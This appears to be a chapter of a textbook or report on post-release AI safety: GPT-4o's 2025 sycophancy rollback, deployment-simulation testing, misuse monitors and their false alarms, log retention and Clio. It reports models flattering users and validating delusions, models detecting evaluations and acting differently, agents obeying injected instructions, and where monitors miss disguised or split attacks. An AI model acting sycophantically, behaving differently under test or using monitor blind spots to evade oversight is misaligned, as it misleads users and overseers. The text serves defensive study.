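A system can also pass its tests and then fail when nobody is attacking it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model's responses were *sycophantic*, meaning that they were too focused on pleasing the user. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This was a malfunction, since nobody had misused the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) candidly describes what the company knew before the release.

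The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

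The update then went through the usual checks. It generally did well on the company's standard test sets, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The small number of users who tried the new version in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions of a product on real users, seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

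None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, also has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

OpenAI did have one warning. Experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against the update's good scores. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

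A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether users approved of the answers, and flattery tends to win approval. With a thousand times as many users, OpenAI would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model. The rule of three does not cover this kind of mistake, because it assumes that testers recognise a failure when they see one.

The fault became clear within days of release. Users complained widely over the weekend. VentureBeat (2025) described reports that the model was supporting outright delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI was monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were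 using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy, which should catch the problem next time, but it wrote them only after users had found it. It committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try a model before release in some cases, and promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. The company admitted that its tests would not catch everything, and that it had not been focusing on people who turn to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year before.

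### Whether better tests would close the gap

Better tests before release could catch many of the problems that providers now discover afterwards. OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, which would have taken little effort compared with withdrawing a model. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already exists, so the two weaker models could have been much harder to get past. Companies can also learn from earlier tests, as OpenAI does when it checks new models against bypasses that testers found in earlier ones. In OpenAI's own tests of bypasses for computer-security requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

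Tests have also become more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an old model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then count the bad answers. The company used about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed, and compared its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour with what happened after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, much smaller than the errors in the extrapolations by Jones and colleagues. However, most of the 20 behaviours were common enough to count directly.

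This method also helps with models that recognise tests. The AI Security Institute noticed a few cases in which a model recognised that it was being evaluated and behaved differently. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, the model labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations, 5.4% of the real ones and almost all of the traditional tests as tests. A provider can therefore be more confident that a model behaves similarly in the simulation and in use.

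In the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues are more cautious about the forecasts. They looked at behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. In the categories where they could compare the two methods, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and tests built from deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But across all 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst forecast was 1.7 instances per 100,000 turns for a behaviour that later occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, a 21-fold underestimate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

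Rare failures are a harder problem. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose the imagined assistant's safeguards fail against a tenth of its 100 serious attempts a day. If each conversation is a single message, that is one failure in a million. The simulation could not measure a rate that low, but ten people a day would still get what they wanted. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red-teaming, not a replacement. Red-teamers can concentrate on rare dangers, but they have to guess what attackers will try.

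More computing power would let a provider simulate more conversations and find rarer failures, but it would not show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked, because nobody used those abilities in conversations with the old model. The sample is also incomplete. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations whose users allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so a careful fraudster could avoid the sample by changing one setting. They excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' products and conversations with attached files.

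A finite set of tests can show that a failure exists and put an upper limit on how often it happens under the test conditions. No number of clean tests can set such a limit for conditions that arise only after release, when attackers have studied the finished product and customers have connected it to new tools. Even the most realistic of these tests relies on records of how people used an earlier system. A provider without such records can use public collections of conversations, but in OpenAI's comparison this raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI also searched the simulated conversations for unfamiliar problems, but only for new misbehaviour by the model, so it could have missed a new kind of misuse by users.

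## Automatic monitors and their false alarms

According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Automatic monitors, which providers use after release to check conversations as they happen, are among the main safeguards of this kind. They can miss misuse or flag legitimate use. Because misuse is rare, a monitor that does very well in a test can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags.

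### How a monitor checks one conversation

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by three design choices: which part of the conversation it receives, when it checks, and how it turns that input into a suspicion score. The provider then sets a *threshold*, and the monitor flags the conversation the first time a score reaches it.

A monitor can score the request and also the answer after every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. If the model acts as an agent, the monitor can also check each tool call before it runs, which is the last chance to stop an action such as sending an email.

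A monitor's *recall* is the share of misuse that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate use that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging generally raises both. A monitor that flags every conversation has perfect recall, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

One way to produce the score is to train a model solely for that purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content that the system permits and forbids. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language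 model then writes example requests and answers of both kinds. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples and add known ways of bypassing safeguards. Anthropic trains its classifiers on these examples and a set of harmless text.

One classifier checks the request. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer. The second check has to run before the answer is complete because users see the text as it is written, and the service cannot take back what they have already read.

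Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in all (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it much easier to defend than a filter that customers would tolerate.

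Anthropic then trained a more permissive version with rules about chemical weapons only. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated bypass attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. People had not spent thousands of hours attacking this version, as they had the earlier one, so the 2025 results did not show that one system could both withstand long red-teaming and keep refusals low.

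### Probes and cascades

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that Anthropic built to use less computing power and be harder to bypass. Further testing had found answers that looked harmless when classified without the request. Anthropic therefore replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the request. On its own, this change increased the computing power the monitor needed by half.

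The largest savings came from cascades and from *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it has learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

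*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*).

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes *x* to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes made about as many errors as Gemini models that read and judged the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A probe scores each token, and its accuracy depended heavily on how it combined those scores. One that averaged them over the whole input missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs, because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The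 probe the researchers selected uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 3%. It still missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

In a *cascade*, a monitor that uses little compute handles the clear cases and passes the rest to a monitor that uses more. Google's cascade lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to a Gemini model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

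In Anthropic's final design, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of the two scores determines whether the service refuses. The design can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because flagged exchanges go to the classifier instead of being refused immediately.

The table compares this design with earlier ones. A bypass counts as "high-risk" if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

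| Anthropic's design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk bypasses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one high-risk bypass, which took 30 hours, and none that worked for all eight questions. These counts are too small to establish that the final design is harder to bypass than the first. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the reward programme found universal bypasses for the cascade of two classifiers,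 using automated tools and substantial effort.

The evidence for the drop in the computing required is much stronger. The refusal rate is far below the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but only modestly below the 0.073% of the first design in the table, which is the like-for-like comparison. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the imagined service would issue 5,000 refusals a day, nearly all of them to people with a legitimate purpose.

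### Specialised guards and general models

A company that builds on someone else's model can buy or download a *guard model*, a classifier made for filtering, or it can ask a general language model to act as a *judge*. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared the two on a benchmark named BELLS. They asked six general models whether each request was harmful, and all six scored higher overall than any of the five guards. One guard, LLM Guard, detected none of the plainly harmful requests in nine of eleven categories. GPT-4 detected all of those about weapons of mass destruction and 97% of those about malware and hacking. Plain requests were a harsh test for some of the guards, which mainly recognise the patterns of known bypasses. Still, a company that relied on such a guard alone would have had little protection.

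The general models' answers did not always match their verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it classed as harmful in a separate check. This suggests that a separate check can help even when the same model runs it.

A year later, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and found more mixed results. The best guard, Qwen3Guard, detected 94.9% of plainly worded harmful requests and the best general model detected 93.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guards were typically about five times faster. On harmless requests worded like a bypass attempt, the median guard raised a false alarm half the time, compared with 14% of the time for the median general model. The systems were also tested on *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that a model will read. The best guards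 detected more than 90% of injections and the best general model detected 69%, though the researchers had told the general models to look for harm, not injection.

Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 300 harmless requests. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean up to 100,000 false alarms a day on the imagined service. Waibl and colleagues also left borderline requests out of this test, which probably cause many of the false alarms in practice.

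Training a monitor specifically for one field can improve detection in that field. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from agent sessions. They set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of legitimate sessions in a calibration set. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general model. But on single requests, the general models did better at low false-positive rates. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks, the probe cut the share that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt.

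General models are also expensive to use as judges. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a judge about as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of a service. Long agent sessions add to the cost, because a judge that rereads the whole transcript after each of *n* messages reads *n*(*n* + 1)/2 messages in total, or 2,628 for a session of 72. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built slowed the service at its busiest by only 0.6% when it ran on a fifth graphics processor, separate from the four that ran the model, and by 4.8% when it shared those four.

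### Flagging an agent at the right moment

A monitor for agents has to flag misuse in time to stop it, because nobody can recall stolen data once the agent has sent it. Few benchmarks measure this timing, so Pramod and colleagues built one from about 6,200 agent transcripts. In 1,165 of them, a user gives the agent a series of requests. About half of these series add up to a harmful goal that no single request reveals, and the others are harmless. Another 582 transcripts mix harmless requests into the harmful series. In 1,644, the agent begins a harmful series but refuses at some point. The remaining 2,828 involve prompt injection, in which a tool result such as an email contains an outsider's instruction that the agent either follows or declines.

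For each harmful transcript, the *harm window* is the interval

*W* = [*E*, *X*],

where *E* is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful and *X* is the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one example of 72 messages, the agent commits to sending a company's employees a fake security notice at message 25. Passwords come back, and at message 68 the agent emails the stolen data to the attacker. The window runs from 25 to 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft.

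If *t* is the message at which a monitor first raises a flag, its designers should maximise

P(*t* is in *W*, given a harmful transcript)

while keeping

P(any flag, given a legitimate transcript) ≤ α.

Pramod and colleagues allow a monitor to flag up to 10% of legitimate transcripts (α = 0.1). They give no credit for early or late flags.

They also report each monitor's *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. Take one harmful and one legitimate case at random, and let *S*₊ and *S*₋ be their scores. Then

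AUC = P(*S*₊ > *S*₋) + ½ P(*S*₊ = *S*₋).

AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them, all running on the general model Gemma 4. "In window" is the share of harmful transcripts in which the first flag fell inside the harm window.

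| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: AUC | Split requests: in window | Injection: AUC | Injection: in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Whole transcript; the intent behind the tasks | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | over the 10% limit |
| Whole transcript; the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Passages that a first call picks out; a second call scores them | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

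The monitor that judged intent was the best of the four at ranking split requests, but on injection it did barely better than chance. Even at its strictest setting, it flagged 63% of legitimate transcripts, well above the 10% limit. Pramod and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers have tuned monitors too closely to single threats.

That seems right, although the score of 0.52 also depends on what the benchmark counts as harm. Its legitimate injection transcripts also contain an attacker's instruction, but the agent declines to follow it. A monitor that looks for harmful intent anywhere in the transcript will flag both legitimate and harmful transcripts, because both contain it. When the same model judged the agent's action instead, the AUC rose to 0.99.

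The poor timing scores also need careful interpretation. At the 10% limit, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of harmful split-request transcripts, but even the best of them placed its first flag inside the window only half the time. Nearly all the other flags were early, often on a preparatory step or on the user's request just before the window opened. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

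Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on its use. An early flag may cut off harmless work if it ends the session, but early is better if the flag only starts a record of a possible fraudster. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where harm would have begun. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms, but an investigator might well want to know that someone had made the request.

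All of this evidence is synthetic. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools in the new transcripts, and language models decided where the window opened for split requests. When two different models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in 67.5% of them. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing monitors than for predicting how well a monitor would perform on real traffic.

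### The monitor's own specification

Using a larger model did not make up for asking the monitor to judge intent instead of actions. Pramod and colleagues ran the intent monitor on a series of Qwen models, the largest more than ten times the size of the smallest, and its AUC on injection stayed between 0.58 and 0.71. The version that judged actions scored between 0.81 and 0.98.

A monitor has its own specification, with gaps like those in a usage policy. People choose the rules in a constitution, the wording of a judge's question and the examples used to train a probe. The guard models in the study, for example, had no category for the failure in which an agent obeys an outsider's instructions.

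Combining different kinds of monitor helps with some of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and that the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone. But both were trained using the same rules about weapons, so the combination would probably do little against harms that those rules omit. A provider can add a category of harm and retrain its monitor, but only after it learns that the category is missing. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time also cannot recognise a task that someone has split across several accounts.

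### Ten million conversations a day

Most of a monitor's alarms may be false, even for misuse it recognises well. Axelsson (2000) used a medical example to explain why in an article on intrusion detection. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a town of a million, the test finds 99 of the 100 people who are ill, but also gives a positive result to 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

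The corresponding figure for a monitor is its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are misuse. If π is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

The imagined service has 100 cases of serious misuse among 10 million conversations a day, so π is 0.00001. Suppose its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so its precision is 90/10,090, or about 0.9%. Perfect recall would hardly change this, because it would add only ten true alarms. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 for half of all alarms to be true.

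A second stage improves precision much more. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones, 85.5 true alarms and 200 false ones remain on an average day. Precision rises to 85.5/285.5, or about 30%, while overall recall falls only to 85.5%. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each case, daily review time falls from 336 hours to less than ten.

The provider has to measure that 2% on conversations the first stage has already flagged. The legitimate ones are those that look most like misuse, so a second monitor will usually make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. Cascades work best when the two stages make different kinds of error, which is a practical reason to pair a probe with a text classifier.

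The 10% limit on false alarms that Pramod and colleagues used would be far too loose for this service. Their main set of split requests has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 legitimate ones. At that limit, the monitor with an AUC of 0.96 catches 95.6% of the harmful transcripts. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones, it raises 556 true alarms and 58 false ones, a precision of about 90%. At the same rates, the imagined service would get 96 true alarms and a million false ones every day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days. The researchers set the limit to compare monitors, and they caution against treating high AUCs as proof that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

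### Setting the threshold

A high AUC does not guarantee that a monitor will catch anything at a strict threshold, because AUC also reflects its performance at thresholds far too loose to use. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of 38 harmful cases. Two other monitors in the same test had thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, but their false alarm rates on new cases were 19% and 20%. The test was small, and Gao had decided beforehand that fewer than 40 harmful cases would not support a firm conclusion. Still, one such result is enough to show that a provider has to measure recall at the threshold it will use.

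Frequent checks also add false alarms. If a monitor checks a legitimate session ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Successive checks of the same session tend to give the same result, so the true figure is probably lower, but it can still be well above 5%. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by the share of whole sessions that the probe flagged, rather than the share of single passages.

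Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. The simplest method is to use the highest score among a number of independent legitimate cases. Gao's formula for the number of cases amounts to the rule of three, under which the provider needs about 3/α cases to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no higher than α. That is about 60 cases for a rate of 5%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 333,000 for one in 111,000. A large service has that many conversations within an hour, but a random sample of 333,000 from the imagined service would include about three cases of serious misuse. Those cases could well have the highest scores. If nobody removed them, the provider would set the threshold too high and miss similar misuse later.

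### Who bears the false alarms

An average false-positive rate hides large differences between users. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless requests about computer security. Alfano and colleagues found almost the same ratio, with false alarms on 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.7% of harmless security requests. Judges had the same problem, with Gemini 2.5 Flash flagging 0.3% of the ordinary requests and 14% of the harmless security ones.

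The researchers chose those security requests because they resemble attacks, so a security worker would probably set off fewer false alarms over a whole day than the figures suggest. But some people make requests like these all day. If each request has a 6.7% chance of a false alarm and the requests are independent, someone who makes twenty has a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. For twenty ordinary coding requests, the chance is 13%.

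Scientists have the same problem with monitors that look for weapons-related requests. Sharma and colleagues report that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. A system that refuses only 0.05% of all traffic could therefore still regularly obstruct a biologist who studies dangerous viruses.

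When a provider sets the threshold, it decides, explicitly or not, how to share out these errors. Kramár and colleagues published the weights they used: 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security requests. With these weights, it is worth wrongly flagging up to 2.5% more of the harmless security requests to catch 1% more of the attacks, but not worth wrongly flagging even 0.2% more of the ordinary requests. This is reasonable for a product with few security specialists among its users, but it means those specialists face more of the false alarms. Vetted access, which Anthropic and OpenAI offer to security professionals, spares some of them. Students and hobbyists who cannot show professional credentials are more likely to remain subject to the filter.

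## Keeping records and finding misuse across requests and accounts

A monitor that checks one conversation at a time will find little to flag when someone uses an account to request a single bank notice every morning. To notice the pattern, the provider needs a record of the earlier requests and some reason to think they came from the same person. Detection therefore depends not only on classifiers but also on decisions about what to store, how long to keep it, whose name to store it under, and who may read it.

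### What to store and for how long

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of traffic through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call its models. The logs may contain prompts and responses, and data derived from them, such as a classifier's verdict. Keeping only the verdicts could protect privacy, but it would make it harder to find past misuse that the classifiers weren't built to detect. For example, if a provider learns in June of a kind of fraud that none of its classifiers covers, it can search May's prompts and responses for earlier cases only if it kept the text.

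OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. Anthropic adopted the same period for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as an espionage campaign or hundreds of attempts to get past a safeguard, becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans, so the new rule mainly affected businesses with *zero data retention*, under which a provider discards each prompt and answer after processing the request. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the rule: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

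If the imagined assistant handled 10 million conversations a day, a 30-day record would contain 300 million conversations, about 3,000 of them serious misuse. If a fraud were spread evenly over 90 days, the record would never contain more than a third of its requests at once, unless an early flag led the provider to keep the older ones. Neither company's explanation of its rules offers evidence for keeping records for 30 days rather than 10 or 90.

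### Whose name is on the record, and who may read it

Stored requests are much more useful if the provider can tell which ones came from the same person. Companies can attach safety identifiers to their OpenAI traffic to make this possible. Without them, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a whole company's access to certain models if it detects enough suspicious computer-security activity from that company.

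Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged the content, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. This protects users from employees who might read conversations out of curiosity, but it also means people will rarely see a conversation that no automated system has flagged.

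### What the developer, the host and the deploying company can see

One company may develop a model, a second may run it on its servers and a third may build the product that people use. One company can also do all three, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When the roles are separate, the information is divided among the companies, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) describe in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. The table shows how it is usually divided.

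| Company | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Traffic on its own apps and API | Conversations on another company's cloud, unless the contract provides for sharing them |
| Cloud host | Prompts and answers that pass through its servers, and the business account they belong to | Which end user wrote a prompt, unless the deploying company passes that on |
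| Deploying company | Its users' accounts and their behaviour in its product | What the same people do with the model elsewhere |

Contract terms can quickly change which companies see customers' prompts and answers. Amazon's Bedrock service hosts models from several developers. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts to earlier Claude models on Bedrock had stayed within Amazon's systems. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. The security firm Securosis objected that Amazon had given up its role as a neutral broker.

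Amazon has since replaced that arrangement. AWS's *Data retention* lists the sharing mode as "legacy" and describes another in which Amazon staff do any human review and the developer does not see the content. However, when Anthropic updated its rules for vetted security users in October 2026, it wrote that Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated flags, so a customer could reasonably be unsure who might read its prompts.

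The host also decides how much traffic to keep. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged. The second policy protects ordinary users' privacy much better, but it discards requests that looked innocent when they arrived. An investigator would need those requests to reconstruct a task that someone had split into harmless-looking parts.

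### Grouping conversations with Clio

Nobody can read 300 million conversations, and a classifier detects only the categories that someone has chosen. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built so its staff could see what people were doing without specifying in advance what to look for.

A language model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Another program turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm named *k-means* then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It places *k* centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats. Each round reduces, or at least does not increase, the total squared distance

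Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding for conversation *i* and *μ*ᵢ is the centre of its group. A larger language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary. The system then arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings, which staff can browse on a map.

For research on ordinary use, Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes groups whose summaries contain private information. Researchers see only the remaining groups. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off both protections and can link the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees may then read flagged conversations, so Clio helps staff choose which conversations to read.

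Clio exposed several kinds of coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were automated and working together, and the company removed them. Another network used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play across many accounts. In a third case, a few accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude. A search for matching text would have missed some of these groups, but all of them produced a lot of similar traffic, which makes abuse easiest for a grouping tool to find.

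Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. A model scored conversations for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared the average score for each group of conversations with how often the classifiers had flagged it, finding a correlation of 0.71. Where the two disagreed, the researchers found mistakes that nobody was likely to have tested for. The classifiers had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the model's scores as correct, so it would not reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

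To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio describes ordinary use roughly correctly. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, because the artificial conversations came from tidy categories and nobody was trying to hide anything.

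Rare misuse is harder to find. Clio cost $48.81 to run on 100,000 conversations. A sample of that size from the imagined assistant's traffic would contain one case of serious misuse on average, and one conversation cannot form a group. Running Clio on a full day's traffic would cost about $4,900, but that traffic would contain only 100 cases, probably of many kinds. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case and cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

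### What Clio has become

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has begun to let outsiders use it. In a pilot in spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation nonprofit METR each studied about 250,000 conversations, seeing only categories and percentages. Some categories involved people breaking Anthropic's rules, and the company passed these to its safeguards team. It also withheld or altered less than 5% of the categories in each study because they described how people got around its safeguards.

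The pilot showed that results depend heavily on how a researcher words the question, and Anthropic found that errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside teams instead tested theirs on a public collection of conversations, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. An investigator who relied on the summaries alone would have the same difficulty, so it matters that Anthropic's safety staff can open the conversations behind them.

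### Adding up evidence about one user

Clio finds groups of similar conversations, but someone working alone on a harmful project may send requests that have little in common except the account they come from. *Stateful monitoring* judges each request together with earlier ones, and a simple calculation shows why this can help.

Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning a serious attack, and each of that person's requests is only twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate user. One such request raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, which is no reason to act. If the requests are independent evidence, twenty of them multiply the odds by

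2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000,

which makes the user about ten times more likely to be an attacker than not. If the same person uses five accounts and the provider cannot connect them, four requests per account multiply the odds for each by only 16, leaving them at about 1 in 6,000. Independence is a generous assumption. A security worker's requests may all look suspicious for the same innocent reason, so the twentieth adds much less than the first.

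Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how well stateful monitoring works in practice. They first needed tasks for which a strong model's help would matter, and measured that help as

Δ = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak),

the share of tasks that an attacker completes with the strong model minus the share that a weak model completes alone. Many existing tests were unsuitable because weak models could already do the tasks or strong ones did not refuse them. Brown and colleagues had a model write 4,800 candidate questions on dangerous topics. They kept those that several strong models answered in the same way, that safety-trained models refused and that weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions survived, along with some on computer security.

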